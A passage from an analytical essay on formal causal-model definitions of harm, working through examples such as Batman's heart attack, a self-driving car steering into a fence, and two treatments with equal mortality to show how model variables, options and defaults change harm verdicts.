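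Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, points out that a modeller who adds a variable must allow for interventions on it. If $K$ were only shorthand for "the ball hits and the heart is still beating", nobody could set it to 0 while both of those things were true, and the last row of the table would make no sense. So $K$ has to be a separate event. Holding it at 0 describes a case in which the ball hits a healthy Batman but doesn't kill him, perhaps because of his armour.

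Some useful variables are less concrete than this. Halpern takes an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn in which a bulb has two power sources and a switch that connects one or the other. Both sources are on and the switch selects the second, so the first seems irrelevant to the light. But the equation for the bulb also describes a stranger device in which the second source acts as the switch. When the second source is on, the bulb lights if either the first source or the original switch is on. When it is off, the bulb lights only if the first source is on and the original switch is off. In this device, the first source does seem to contribute to the light.

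A model with variables only for the switch, the bulb and the two sources cannot distinguish the devices. Halpern separates them by adding a variable for each way the bulb can be lit. The first source is then a cause in the strange device but not in the ordinary one. He uses the 2005 definition, but the modified definition gives the same answers if being part of a cause counts as being a cause. He concedes that these "structuring" variables may not correspond to any component of the circuit. Intervening on one of them might mean that a connection is faulty.

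Adding a variable can even make it unnecessary to change the definition of causation. Suppose one man loads a gun that his partner never fires, while a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition could count loading the unfired gun as a cause of the death, and they revised the definition in 2005 to avoid this. Halpern shows that adding a variable for whether the partner fires the loaded gun would have avoided it under the 2001 definition. He also proves that whenever something is a cause under the 2001 definition but not the 2005 one, adding certain variables stops it from being a cause under the 2001 definition. The variables he constructs in the proof can be unnatural, though, and in some applications there is little freedom to add any. When engineers trace software errors, for example, the program's specification determines the variables.

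### Whether more detail can reverse the verdict again

If adding two variables can change the verdict on Batman's heart attack, adding two more might change it back. They could if the modeller were free to alter the story, so Halpern rules that out by defining a conservative extension, a model with added variables that keeps every relation among the old variables unchanged. For each old variable $X$, any setting of the other old variables must give $X$ the same value in both models in every context. The finer Batman model meets this condition, because substituting its equations for $S$ and $K$ into the equation for $D$ gives $D = \max(H, \min(C, 1 - H))$, which always equals $\max(H, C)$.

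Halpern proves that even conservative extensions can switch a causal verdict back and forth forever. He starts with two unrelated events, $A = 1$ and $B = 1$, so $A = 1$ is not a cause of $B = 1$.

1. Add a variable $X$ whose actual value is 1, whatever $A$ is, and let $B$ be 0 only if $A$ and $X$ are both 0. Changing $A$ still makes no difference to $B$ unless someone also changes $X$, so the extension is conservative. But the 2005 definition allows us to set $X$ to 0, and $B$ then depends on $A$. $A = 1$ has become a cause.
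2. Add $Y$, which copies $X$. Let $B$ be 0 if $A$, $X$ and $Y$ are all 0, and also if $A$ is 1 while $X$ and $Y$ differ. The 2005 definition has a further requirement: with $A$ at its actual value, the outcome must still occur even if some of the altered variables return to their actual values. If $X$ is 0 and $Y$ returns to 1, they differ and $B$ is 0. The requirement fails, so $A = 1$ has stopped being a cause.

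Adding more pairs of variables repeats the two steps, and this can go on forever. Halpern calls the result "somewhat disconcerting" but doesn't think it matters much in practice. A child may believe that throwing a rock is all it takes to break a bottle, and later learn that the rock has to hit it. The child's causal judgments should then change. After a few such discoveries, any features still missing from the model are probably irrelevant except in very abnormal circumstances, because otherwise people would have noticed them sooner.

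Halpern makes this precise by ranking possible worlds by how normal they are. An event now counts as a cause only if the imagined world that reveals the dependence is at least as normal as the actual one. He also assumes that the model "respects the equations" for each added variable, meaning that no world in which the variable departs from its equation is at least as normal as the actual world. In step 1, the world with $X = 0$ violates the equation for $X$, so it can no longer make $A = 1$ a cause. Under these assumptions, a single event that is not a cause in a model is not a cause in any conservative extension of it either. For a combination of events, Halpern proves the weaker result that it can never go from cause to non-cause and back to cause. It can still go from non-cause to cause, and in his example with votes and optical scanners it then goes back to being a non-cause.

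### The effect on harm runs one way

Both results concern the 2005 definition, but the definition of harm uses the modified one, which Halpern set out in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The modified definition doesn't allow $X$ to be set to 0, because its actual value is 1. Step 1 therefore doesn't make $A = 1$ a cause, and the alternation above never starts.

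If a single event $X = x$ harmed someone in a model $M$, it also harmed them in any conservative extension $M'$ with the same outcome variable, utilities and default. This follows from Halpern's proof that the two models agree on every statement that involves only the variables of $M$, including statements about interventions. The actual outcome is therefore the same in $M'$, so H1 still holds. H2 held in $M$ because setting $X$ to some $x'$, with certain variables $W$ held at their actual values, gave a better outcome. That statement involves only the variables of $M$, so it is also true in $M'$, where $W$ has the same actual values. AC3 holds automatically for a single variable. H3 involves only $X$ and the outcome, so strict harm in $M$ is also strict harm in $M'$.

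A conservative extension can, however, reverse a verdict of no harm. Suppose a pickpocket takes a tourist's wallet, and an accomplice would have taken it if the pickpocket hadn't. Let $A$ be 1 if the pickpocket takes the wallet and $B$ be 1 if the tourist loses it. With only these variables, $B$ is 1 whatever $A$ is, so the verdict is that the pickpocket did no harm. Now add $X$, which is 1 if the accomplice takes the wallet, with the equations $X = 1 - A$ and $B = \max(A, X)$. The relation between $A$ and $B$ is the same as before. But $X$ is actually 0, and if we hold it there and set $A$ to 0, the tourist keeps the wallet. The verdict is now that the pickpocket harmed the tourist, and no further conservative extension can reverse it.

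A combination of events can stop counting as a cause, as the heart attack and the cannonball did. Once the heart attack satisfies AC2 by itself, it does so in every later extension, so the pair never counts as a cause again. For any combination, the verdict can change from no to yes and back to no, but then it stays no. The modified definition rules out the sequence yes, no, yes without the assumptions about normality that Halpern had needed.

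A conservative extension can't change the counterfactual comparative account's verdict in either direction, because the account's conditions, C1 to C3, mention only the event and the outcome. The drawback is that, on this account, neither Batman's heart attack nor the theft of the wallet counts as harm.

Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, a finer model can help someone who alleges that a single event did harm, but it can never help the accused. It is also too easy to build a finer model that helps the accuser. For any event $A = 1$ and any later outcome $B = 1$, we can add a variable $X = 1 - A$ and keep the old equation for $B$, except that $B$ is 0 when $A$ and $X$ are both 0. Since $X$ is 1 whenever $A$ is 0, that exception never arises unless someone intervenes on $X$, so the extension is conservative. But $X$ is actually 0, and if we hold it at 0 and set $A$ to 0, $B$ becomes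 0. This makes $A = 1$ an actual cause of $B = 1$ in the finer model.

This recipe implies that a butler who sneezed that morning killed Batman. The definition of a conservative extension doesn't block the recipe, so any objection has to be to the equations. They require an event that would have happened if the butler hadn't sneezed, and they imply that Batman would have survived if neither the sneeze nor that event had happened. There was no such event, unlike in the wallet case, where the accomplice really was standing there.

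### Whether normality would also block the Batman verdict

Halpern's condition on normality would stop the sneeze from counting as harmful, because the recipe needs a world in which $X$ departs from its equation. Unfortunately, it would also stop the heart attack from counting as harmful. In the last row of the table, $C$ is 1 and $S$ is 0, so the equation for $K$ gives 1, but $K$ is 0. Batman dies in the other permitted comparisons, whether we hold $S$ at 1 or leave $K$ free. If the model respects the equation for $K$, the last row is not normal enough to count, and the heart attack is again judged harmless.

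The normality condition causes no difficulty here under the 2005 definition. That definition lets us set $C$ to 0 and compare Batman's death with a world in which he has no heart attack and no cannonball hits him, which is surely more normal than what happened. The heart attack is therefore already a cause in the coarse model. The cannonball is also a cause in that model, and the extra variables are needed to rule it out. Under the modified definition, the heart attack is not a cause in the coarse model, and adding variables has to make it one, which is exactly the kind of change the normality condition is meant to prevent.

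A modeller could deny that the condition applies to $K$. It would be odd for a healthy man to survive a direct hit from a cannonball, but it is also odd for a man to die of a heart attack a millisecond before one hits him, and it isn't clear which world is more normal. Halpern himself calls the condition "clearly quite a strong one". Beckers and colleagues leave normality out of their definition of harm. Putting it back would make the verdict on Batman depend on a ranking of worlds as well as on a list of variables.

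Intermediate variables can also produce a verdict of harm that is much harder to accept. In an example that Beckers and colleagues compare to *Sophie's Choice*, someone must decide which of two children will live. She chooses the first, and the second dies. Choosing the second would have been equally bad for her, and the default is the utility of both children living. If the model contains only her choice and the outcome, H2 fails, so the choice did not harm her.

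Suppose we now add a variable for whether each child lives. The first child actually lives, so we may hold that fixed and switch the choice to the second child. Both children then live, so the choice counts as having strictly harmed her. Beckers and colleagues accept this verdict as another case of actual causation without but-for dependence. But the verdict compares what happened with an outcome that she could not have brought about by either choice. It also fits poorly with their own advice to package all the parts of an outcome into one variable, so that nobody can intervene on them separately. A modeller who followed that advice strictly would have no separate variable for the first child's life, and so would find no harm.

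Software can search for the variables to hold fixed, but it can't supply variables missing from the model. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) present the first algorithm guaranteed to find every actual cause of an outcome under the modified definition. In their experiments on randomly generated models, it was practical for up to 15 variables. Given the five-variable model of Suzy and Billy's rocks, it returns Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit. Batman's finer model has the same structure, so the corresponding causes are the heart attack and the stopping of his heart. In the coarse model, the only cause is the heart attack and the cannonball together. Woydt and colleagues take the model as given and treat building it as a separate problem.

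### Following harm along chosen paths

Richens, Beard and Thompson handle preemption differently. Their basic definition, like the counterfactual comparative account, holds no other variables fixed. Suppose a poisoner brought on Batman's heart attack, and the default action is to leave him alone. Batman would have died anyway, so the harm is 0 in both models. Their path-specific definition lets the user choose which causal paths to measure the effect along. A path is a chain of variables from the action to the outcome, each of which appears in the equation for the next. Variables respond to the default action along the chosen paths and to the agent's actual action along all the others. The resulting outcome replaces the ordinary outcome of the default action in the formula for harm.

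The finer model has two paths from the heart attack to death. Both pass through the stopping of the heart. One then leads directly to death ($H \to S \to D$), and the other first passes through the cannonball's failure to kill ($H \to S \to K \to D$).

- If the user follows only the direct path, the equation for $D$ receives $S = 0$, as it would without the heart attack. The equation for $K$ still receives the actual value $S = 1$, so $K$ stays at 0. Batman lives, and the harm is 1.
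- If the user follows only the path through $K$, the equation for $D$ still receives $S = 1$. Batman dies, and the harm is 0.
- If the user follows both paths, $S$ is 0 and $K$ is 1. Batman dies, and the harm is again 0.

Leaving the path through $K$ out of the comparison has the same effect as holding $K$ at 0 in AC2. Beckers and colleagues observe that a suitable choice of paths reproduces their result here and in the preemption case that Richens and colleagues discuss, though they aren't sure that this will always work. The coarse model has only one path, straight from $H$ to $D$, and the harm along it is 0, so a user who wants to separate the two routes needs to add $K$ first.

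They object that Richens and colleagues do not explain how to choose the paths, which gives the modeller a further degree of freedom "to tailor the results obtained". The Batman example supports this objection, since three choices of path in a single model give harms of 1, 0 and 0. When a self-driving car hits a fence to avoid a worse collision, its manufacturer and its passenger would have reasons to prefer different paths. Under AC2, the modeller chooses the model but not which variables to hold fixed, because the event is a cause if any permitted set of variables reveals a better outcome.

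That automatic search also has a drawback, since it can select a comparison as strange as the one in which both children live. A user of the path-specific definition could avoid that comparison but would have to justify doing so, and Richens and colleagues give no rule for this. Beckers and colleagues don't reject paths altogether, but they want a more principled account of how to choose them.

### Direct and indirect harm in a population

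*Path-specific harm decomposition*, from September 2026, avoids part of this problem by reporting harm along each path separately. It measures the fraction of a population that a treatment makes worse off, and divides the treatment's effect into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable and the part that does not. For example, a cancer drug may affect a patient's health directly and also through its toxicity.

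Let treatment 1 be the drug and treatment 0 be standard care. $T(a)$ is the toxicity that a patient would have under treatment $a$, and $Y(a, T(a'))$ is her health if she received treatment $a$ but her toxicity were what it would have been under $a'$. Higher values of $Y$ are better. The three fractions are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct harm} &= P\{Y(1,T(0)) < Y(0,T(0))\},\\
\text{indirect harm} &= P\{Y(1,T(1)) < Y(1,T(0))\},\\
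\text{total harm} &= P\{Y(1,T(1)) < Y(0,T(0))\}.
\end{aligned}$$

Direct harm counts the patients whom the drug would make worse off even if their toxicity stayed at its level under standard care. Indirect harm counts those whom the drug's effect on toxicity makes worse off, given that they take the drug. Total harm compares only standard care with the drug, including its effect on toxicity, so the direct and indirect fractions need not add up to it. An artificial population of two equally large groups illustrates this.

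| | $Y(0,T(0))$ | $Y(1,T(0))$ | $Y(1,T(1))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The direct path harms everyone in group 1 and helps everyone in group 2, and in both groups the indirect path cancels the effect. Direct harm and indirect harm are therefore each one half, but total harm is zero. An analyst whose model has no variable for $T$ can define only the total, so she cannot express the claim that the drug's direct effect harms half the population. The analyst also chooses the order of the steps. If she changed the toxicity first and the treatment second, passing through $Y(0,T(1))$ instead, the fractions might be different.

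Estimating the outcome $Y(1,T(0))$ from data is also difficult, because no patient can take the drug and have the toxicity that she would have had without it. The paper estimates how this outcome is distributed across the population by assuming that treatment is as good as random among patients with the same recorded characteristics. It also assumes that toxicity is as good as random among patients with the same characteristics and treatment. A randomised trial ensures that the first assumption holds, but not the second, since it doesn't randomise toxicity. The second assumption also relates a patient's toxicity under one treatment to her health under the other, which no experiment can check directly.

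Even when these distributions are known, the fractions remain uncertain because they depend on which outcomes go together in the same patient. In the artificial population, half the patients have a good outcome in each column. If that is all an analyst knows, the patients who do well with the drug might be the same ones who do well under standard care, in which case the drug harms nobody. They might also be the other half, in which case it harms half the population. Total harm could therefore be anywhere between 0 and one half, as could direct and indirect harm, and more data of this kind would not narrow the range.

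Recorded characteristics can narrow the range. Every patient in a group has the same outcome in each column, so an analyst who knows each patient's group can calculate all three fractions exactly. In real data, patients with the same recorded characteristics still differ, so a range usually remains. *Path-specific harm decomposition* computes the range separately for each set of patients with the same characteristics, averages the results, and shows that the averaged range is never wider than the one computed from the whole population.

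## A self-driving car that hits a fence: one crash, three verdicts

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* opens with an example in which the verdict depends on both the range of the action variable and the choice of intermediate events. A self-driving car on a highway detects a stationary car ahead, which it will hit within 8 seconds. It could alert its driver, Bob, but the system allows a driver 10 seconds to react, so it steers into the safety fence instead, and the crash injures Bob. Had it done nothing, the collision would have injured both drivers much more severely. Bob says the car harmed him because, with a warning, he would have swerved into the oncoming traffic, passed the stationary car and returned to his lane unhurt.

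Beckers and colleagues take the 10-second warning from a British debate. The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart recommended that manufacturers, not drivers, should be legally responsible when self-driving cars crash. Manufacturers turned this into a standard under which the driver need not pay attention. If the driver has to take over, the car gives him 10 seconds' notice. If he doesn't respond, it flashes its lights, slows down and stops.

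### The crash in three models

Let $C$ be 1 if the stationary car is there, and let $F$ be 0 if the system does nothing and 1 if it steers into the fence. The outcome $O$ is 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the car. Bob's utility equals $O$, and the default utility is 1.

The coarse model has only these three variables. The system steers only when there is something to avoid, so $F = C$. $O$ is 0.5 if $F = 1$, 0 if $F = 0$ and $C = 1$, and 1 if both are 0. In the actual context $C = 1$, so $F = 1$ and $O = 0.5$. The conditions for harm by steering come out as follows:

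- H1 holds, because 0.5 is below 1.
- AC1 holds, because the car did steer and Bob did get $O = 0.5$.
- AC2 holds only for a worse outcome. The one alternative is $F = 0$, and the only other variable we can hold fixed is $C$, at its actual value of 1. Either way $O$ becomes 0.
- H2 therefore fails, because steering caused the fence injury rather than a worse one, never rather than no injury.

So steering did no harm, and the same is true under the counterfactual comparative account. Under that account, a punch is even a benefit in a similar case from the philosopher Erik Carlson, because the victim would otherwise have been hit with a baseball bat. But the stationary car strictly harmed Bob even in the coarse model, since with $C = 0$ the system would have driven on and he would have been fine.

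Beckers and colleagues add the variables $FH$ for hitting the fence and $CH$ for hitting the car, with $FH = F$ and $CH = \min(C, 1 - FH)$. $O$ is 0.5 if $FH = 1$, 0 if only $CH$ is 1, and 1 if both are 0.

| | $C$ | $F$ | $FH$ | $CH$ | $O$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No steering, nothing held | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No steering, $CH$ held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

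The last row satisfies H2, so steering harmed Bob. H3 compares 0.5 with the middle row's outcome of 0 and fails, so the harm is not strict.

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg discuss essentially the same case under the name "Many Threats". They hold that it involves no harm, and deny that the act caused the milder injury *rather than* no injury. Beckers and colleagues disagree, and object that without a definition of causation nobody can reconstruct how the three reached that view. One way to reach it is to reason from the coarse model, where the denial is correct.

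Bob's model gives $F$ a third value, 2, for alerting him. If he is right about his driving, setting $F$ to 2 makes $FH$ and $CH$ 0 and $O$ 1, with no other variable held fixed. H1, H2 and H3 then all hold, so the system strictly harmed him. This verdict doesn't require $FH$ and $CH$, since adding the alert to the coarse model gives the same result.

### What strict harm adds

If the verdict is harm but not strict harm, the manufacturer can argue that its policy harmed Bob but was justified. Beckers and colleagues point out that in such cases the alternative would have been strictly harmful. Driving straight on would have left Bob at 0, when steering would have given him 0.5.

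Further detail about the crash can't defeat that defence, because no conservative extension can make steering strictly harmful as long as $F$ has just two values. The quantitative measure in *Quantifying Harm*, by contrast, gives a harm of 0 in the coarse model and 0.5 in both of the others, so it doesn't capture the distinction that Bob and the manufacturer are disputing.

H3 is also sensitive to whether the alternative would have been worse or only equally bad. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who leaves a soldier to drown while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if he doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction counts as harm. The harm is strict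 because the soldier would have been equally badly off if the officer had actually attempted a rescue. If the first sharpshooter's bullet would have been slightly more painful, the harm would no longer be strict, and it is hard to believe that such a small difference should matter so much.

Being less bad than the alternative is a doubtful justification anyway. Richens and colleagues give two more cases with exactly the same equations as the finer car model. In one, a thief steals \$1 from a man in a market before a better thief can steal \$2. In the other, a captor is about to torture a prisoner to death, and someone too far away to stop the torture shoots the prisoner, who dies painlessly. With the best outcome as the default, H1 to H3 give harm but not strict harm in both cases. But intuitively, the thief harmed his victim and the shooter did not harm the prisoner. Richens and colleagues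 conclude that we should ask different questions about the two cases, one about the action's direct effect and one about its total effect.

Part of the difference may come from a missing option. The thief could presumably have shouted a warning, and if that option is in the range, the theft is strict harm. The story rules out anything similar for the shooter. Bob made the same complaint about the alert. But the missing option doesn't explain the whole difference, since many people would still say that the thief did harm if no warning could have worked.

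### Could Bob have avoided the crash?

Bob and the manufacturer disagree about what would have happened if the system had alerted him, which is a question of fact. They also disagree about whether a model of this system should include an alert at all, which is a question of representation. The table gives the verdict for each combination of answers, assuming that Bob would hit the stationary car if he were alerted but failed to react in time.

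| Model | Bob could have avoided the crash | He could not |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse, no alert | no harm | no harm |
| Finer, no alert | harm, not strict | harm, not strict |
| Coarse, with alert | strict harm | no harm |
| Finer, with alert | strict harm | harm, not strict |

If Bob could not have avoided the crash, adding the alert to the model does not change the verdict. A court could therefore hear evidence about his driving first and might never have to decide whether the alert belongs in the model. Including $FH$ and $CH$ changes the verdict unless the alert is in the model and would have worked.

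The 10-second standard is weak evidence on the factual question because it is an allowance for drivers in general, including those who were not watching the road, and some drivers take over much faster. Under the amended UN Regulation 157, from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), an automated lane-keeping system that asks the driver to take over (a "transition demand") must also suspend any on-board display the driver is using for other activities, so Bob would have looked up from his film sooner.

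Better records will help with some of this. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027. They require manufacturers to test and monitor their systems and to record data, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). A recording could establish when the sensors picked up the stationary car and how fast Bob was going, but not how he would have responded to an alarm that never sounded. For that, a court would need simulator tests or experts on reaction times, and it would likely get a probability rather than a definite answer.

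When the outcome of alerting Bob is uncertain, the action an engineer would choose may still be one that a court would say harmed him. Suppose that Bob, if alerted, has a 30% chance of escaping unhurt and otherwise hits the car. Alerting him has an expected utility of 0.3 and steering has 0.5, so steering is the better decision. But if there is a fact about whether Bob would have escaped this time, there is also a 30% chance that steering strictly harmed him.

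### Does the system's menu bind the model?

The manufacturer can argue that $F$ should have two values because it represents what this system could do. In the example from Beckers and colleagues, the software had two possible responses to an obstacle this close. An alert would have required different software, so a model that includes an alert describes a different car.

If that argument succeeds, the manufacturer largely controls the standard by which its product is judged. A system that always picks the single option that would actually turn out best for the driver can never strictly harm him, however poor its options are, because every alternative would have been worse. If the manufacturer removes the alert from the software, the system can no longer be found to have strictly harmed Bob by not alerting him. At the extreme, a system that can only steer into fences does no harm of any kind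 by doing so, because the steering variable has only one value and there is no alternative to compare it with.

Bob can reply that the manufacturer chose to limit the system to two responses. Let $R$ be 1 if the manufacturer imposes this limit and 0 if it also allows alerts, and let $A$ be 1 if the system alerts Bob. An unrestricted system alerts him whenever there is an obstacle, so $A = \min(C, 1 - R)$. The system steers if there is an obstacle and it has not alerted him, so $F = \min(C, 1 - A)$. Bob avoids the car if he is alerted, so $CH$ is 1 only if $C$ is 1 and both $FH$ and $A$ are 0.

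In this model the steering harmed Bob but not strictly, because without it he would still have had no warning and would have been about to hit the car. The missing warning strictly harmed him, since with $A = 1$ he escapes. The restriction did too, since with $R = 0$ the system would have alerted him. The three-valued $F$ in Bob's example merges these events into a single act, steering without a warning, much as a four-valued variable merged Barney's two pills. Splitting them seems fairer to both sides, because the system took the best action available to it and the people who limited its options have to answer for those limits. But the manufacturer may reply that it had no real alternative either, perhaps because a regulator approved only the 10-second standard. The dispute about the range of $F$ would then recur for $R$.

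Neither side's model includes the brakes. At 108 km/h a car covers 240 metres in 8 seconds, and to stop within that distance it has to slow by just under 2 metres per second every second, which is gentle braking on a dry road. If the brakes were working and the road wasn't icy, "brake" belongs in the range, and the system then strictly harmed Bob however badly he drives. A regulator has already considered this option. Regulation 157, as it appears on the legal database Lexploria, requires lane-keeping systems to restore their following distance without harsh braking "unless an emergency manoeuvre would become necessary". Beckers and colleagues meant the story as a sketch, which is fine, but a manufacturer's engineers could leave out an option just as easily and with more at stake.

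### What a precise disagreement is worth

Beckers and colleagues write that their analysis "allows for a precise formulation of the source of the disagreement" but is not meant to resolve it. They say more generally that a debate about whether harm occurred "cannot even be had" without being explicit about the causal structure. That is too strong, because courts argued about harm long before structural equations existed. But being explicit does help identify what a disagreement is about. Without a model, Bob and the manufacturer could keep repeating "you harmed me" and "we saved you" without noticing that they disagree about an alert. The models also show which of their disagreements would change the verdict.

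However, it is not always clear which part of the model a dispute is about. In another of their examples, a hospital's image classifier misses an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. Both sides agree that he would probably have lived if a human had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the classifier is the best policy overall, and that his death should be compared only with outcomes that were possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues say that one can model this as a disagreement about the default utility. But the hospital's stated objection is to an alternative, the human reader, which would make it a disagreement about the range.

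Either change clears the hospital, but lowering the default has a broader effect. Leaving the human reader out of the range clears only the choice of the classifier. Lowering the default to the utility of dying makes H1 fail for every possible cause of the death, so even a technician who had deliberately swapped the scans would not count as having harmed the patient. The manufacturer has the same choice. With a default of 0.5, neither the system nor whoever left a car standing on the highway counts as having harmed Bob.

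A court would also need more than a finding of harm to establish liability. Beckers and colleagues treat harm as morally neutral, something a forest fire can cause, so even a finding of strict harm doesn't establish that anyone is to blame. It also doesn't divide responsibility between causes. In 2019 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot bent down for his phone, and the car ran a stop sign at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV, killing a 22-year-old woman. A Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible in 2025, and the next year three state attorneys general asked an appeals court to overturn or reduce the award, the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026) reported. If the driver's inattention and a software failure were both necessary for the crash, the quantitative measure assigns the whole harm to each, so the jury's 33% must have had another basis.

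## Two treatments with equal recovery rates: which options are in the model

Bob's complaint was about an option missing from the model of a single crash. In a model of many patients, a missing option changes how many people a treatment counts as harming. Richens and colleagues introduced the standard example, and *Quantifying Harm* reanalyses it. A disease kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

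Mortality is 20% under each treatment, yet according to Richens and colleagues doctors systematically favour Treatment 1. Richens and colleagues think this is because Treatment 1 does less harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern agree, but the two groups calculate different amounts of harm. Richens and colleagues calculate that Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% and Treatment 2 harms 20%.

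### Where the four figures come from

In the model that Richens and colleagues use, three hidden traits determine what happens to a patient. 50% of patients are robust and recover without treatment, 40% are resistant and get no effect from Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic and die if they take Treatment 2. The traits are independent, so the share of patients with any combination of them is the product of the separate shares. (Without independence, other figures would also fit the same trial results.) Let $T$ be 0 for no treatment, 1 for Treatment 1 and 2 for Treatment 2.

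- If $T = 0$, everyone who is not robust dies, which is 50%.
- If $T = 1$, those who are resistant and not robust die, which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%.
- If $T = 2$, the allergic patients die, which is 20%.

Survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0, so the expected harm of a treatment is simply the share of patients it harms.

Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default action, so a treatment harms the patients who die after it but would have lived without it. None of the patients who die after Treatment 1 are robust, so they would have died anyway, and the harm is 0%. Treatment 2 kills allergic patients whether or not they are robust, and the robust ones would have lived without it. The harm is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10%.

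*Quantifying Harm* allows every option as a comparison, uses actual causation, and sets the default utility at being cured. Treatment 1 kills 20% of patients and harms 16%, those who are not allergic and would have survived with Treatment 2. The remaining 4% are resistant, allergic and not robust, so they die whatever the doctor does, and the paper finds no variable that could be held fixed to save them. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% of patients it kills, because it preempts the disease, much as Batman's heart attack preempted the cannonball.

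Two changes take us from one pair of figures to the other. The first is to compare each treatment with the other as well as with no treatment. This raises the figure for Treatment 1 from 0% to 16% and the figure for Treatment 2 from 10% to 16%. Treatment 2 rises because it now also counts as harming the allergic patients who were not robust but whom Treatment 1 would have cured (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 6%). The second change is to replace but-for dependence with actual causation, which leaves Treatment 1 at 16% and raises Treatment 2 to 20%. If we made the second change first, Treatment 2 would go straight from 10% to 20%, and the extra comparison would add nothing to its figure.

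Those steps give the same results for any default utility higher than the utility of death. But the choice of default could produce the whole disagreement by itself. Beckers and his co-authors allow the default to vary with the context, and *Quantifying Harm* mentions that one could set it at the utility of the default action. Suppose we set it at the utility the patient would have had without treatment. For a patient who is not robust, the default is then the utility of death, so H1 fails and nothing that kills her counts as harm. The figures are again 0% and 10%, even though we have kept all three options and actual causation.

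### Removing an option, and removing the cause of death

From here on, the definition is that of Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, the default utility is being cured, and the three traits remain independent.

If the model leaves out Treatment 2, the only alternative to Treatment 1 is no treatment. The patients who die under Treatment 1 would also die untreated, so Treatment 1 harms nobody. Its harm rises to 16% when Treatment 2 becomes available, even though nothing has changed for the people who take Treatment 1.

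The model also needs variables for how a patient died. Let $K$ be 1 if the drug kills her and $Q$ be 1 if the disease does. $Q$ can be 1 only if she is not robust, no drug has cured her, and $K$ is 0. When Treatment 2 kills an allergic patient, $Q$ is actually 0, so we can hold it at 0 while setting $T$ to 0. She then survives even if she is not robust, so every death after Treatment 2 is a harm.

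Without $K$ and $Q$, that comparison cannot be made, and Treatment 2 harms only the patients whom some other option would have saved. This excludes the 4% who die under every option, so the harm is 20% − 4% = 16%, the same as for Treatment 1.

If the model includes only the treatment and survival, an option harms everyone who dies under it except those who would die under every option. This excepted group is the same whichever option the doctor picks, so harm equals mortality minus a constant, and two treatments with equal mortality always cause equal harm. *Quantifying Harm* can explain the doctors' preference only because its model also includes the cause of death.

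It also rests on an equation that the paper omits, saying that the details of the causal model are unnecessary here. Suppose the 4% receive Treatment 1 and die of the disease. $K$ is actually 0, so we may hold it at 0 and set $T$ to 2. This describes an allergic patient who takes Treatment 2 and doesn't have the fatal reaction. If Treatment 2 has no effect on the disease in allergic patients, the disease still kills her, and the figure for Treatment 1 stays at 16%. But if the drug clears the disease in everyone and also sets off a fatal reaction in some, she survives in this comparison, so Treatment 1 harmed her too and its figure rises to 20%.

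The treatments tie again. Richens and colleagues attribute the deaths from Treatment 2 to an allergic reaction, which fits the second version at least as well as the first. Survival statistics can't distinguish the two versions, although autopsies might.

The table gives the percentage of patients harmed in each model. The rows that name a default action use the formula of Richens and colleagues.

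| Model | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default action: no treatment | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Default action: Treatment 2 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 not an option | 30 | 0 | – |
| All options, cause of death not recorded | 46 | 16 | 16 |
| All options, cause recorded, Treatment 2 useless against the disease in allergic patients | 46 | 16 | 20 |
| All options, cause recorded, Treatment 2 clears the disease in everyone | 50 | 20 | 20 |

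### Subtracting harm from utility

These differences matter if a system uses harm to choose between treatments. Richens and colleagues propose maximising the expected value of $U - \lambda h$, which counts each unit of harm $1+\lambda$ times as heavily as a unit of benefit. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 saves 30% of patients and harms none, while Treatment 2 saves 40% and harms 10%. The net gain is the same, so an agent with $\lambda = 0$ is indifferent between them, while an agent with any positive $\lambda$ chooses Treatment 1.

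Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. They prove that an agent with positive $\lambda$ never chooses such an action. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful here, but only because the default is no treatment. If Treatment 2 is the hospital's standard care and serves as the default, its harm is 0% and that of Treatment 1 is 16%. Treatment 1 is then strictly harmful, and the same agent chooses Treatment 2. The default never ranks below an action with equal expected utility, because the default's harm is zero by definition.

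The rest of the model affects the choice. Suppose a safer version of Treatment 2 kills 18% of patients and cures 82%, and $\lambda$ is 2. The table gives each treatment's expected utility minus twice its expected harm.

| Model | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default action: no treatment | 0.80 | 0.64 | Treatment 1 |
| All options, cause of death not recorded | 0.47 | 0.53 | Treatment 2 |
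| All options, cause recorded, Treatment 2 useless against the disease in allergic patients | 0.47 | 0.46 | Treatment 1 |
| All options, cause recorded, Treatment 2 clears the disease in everyone | 0.40 | 0.46 | Treatment 2 |

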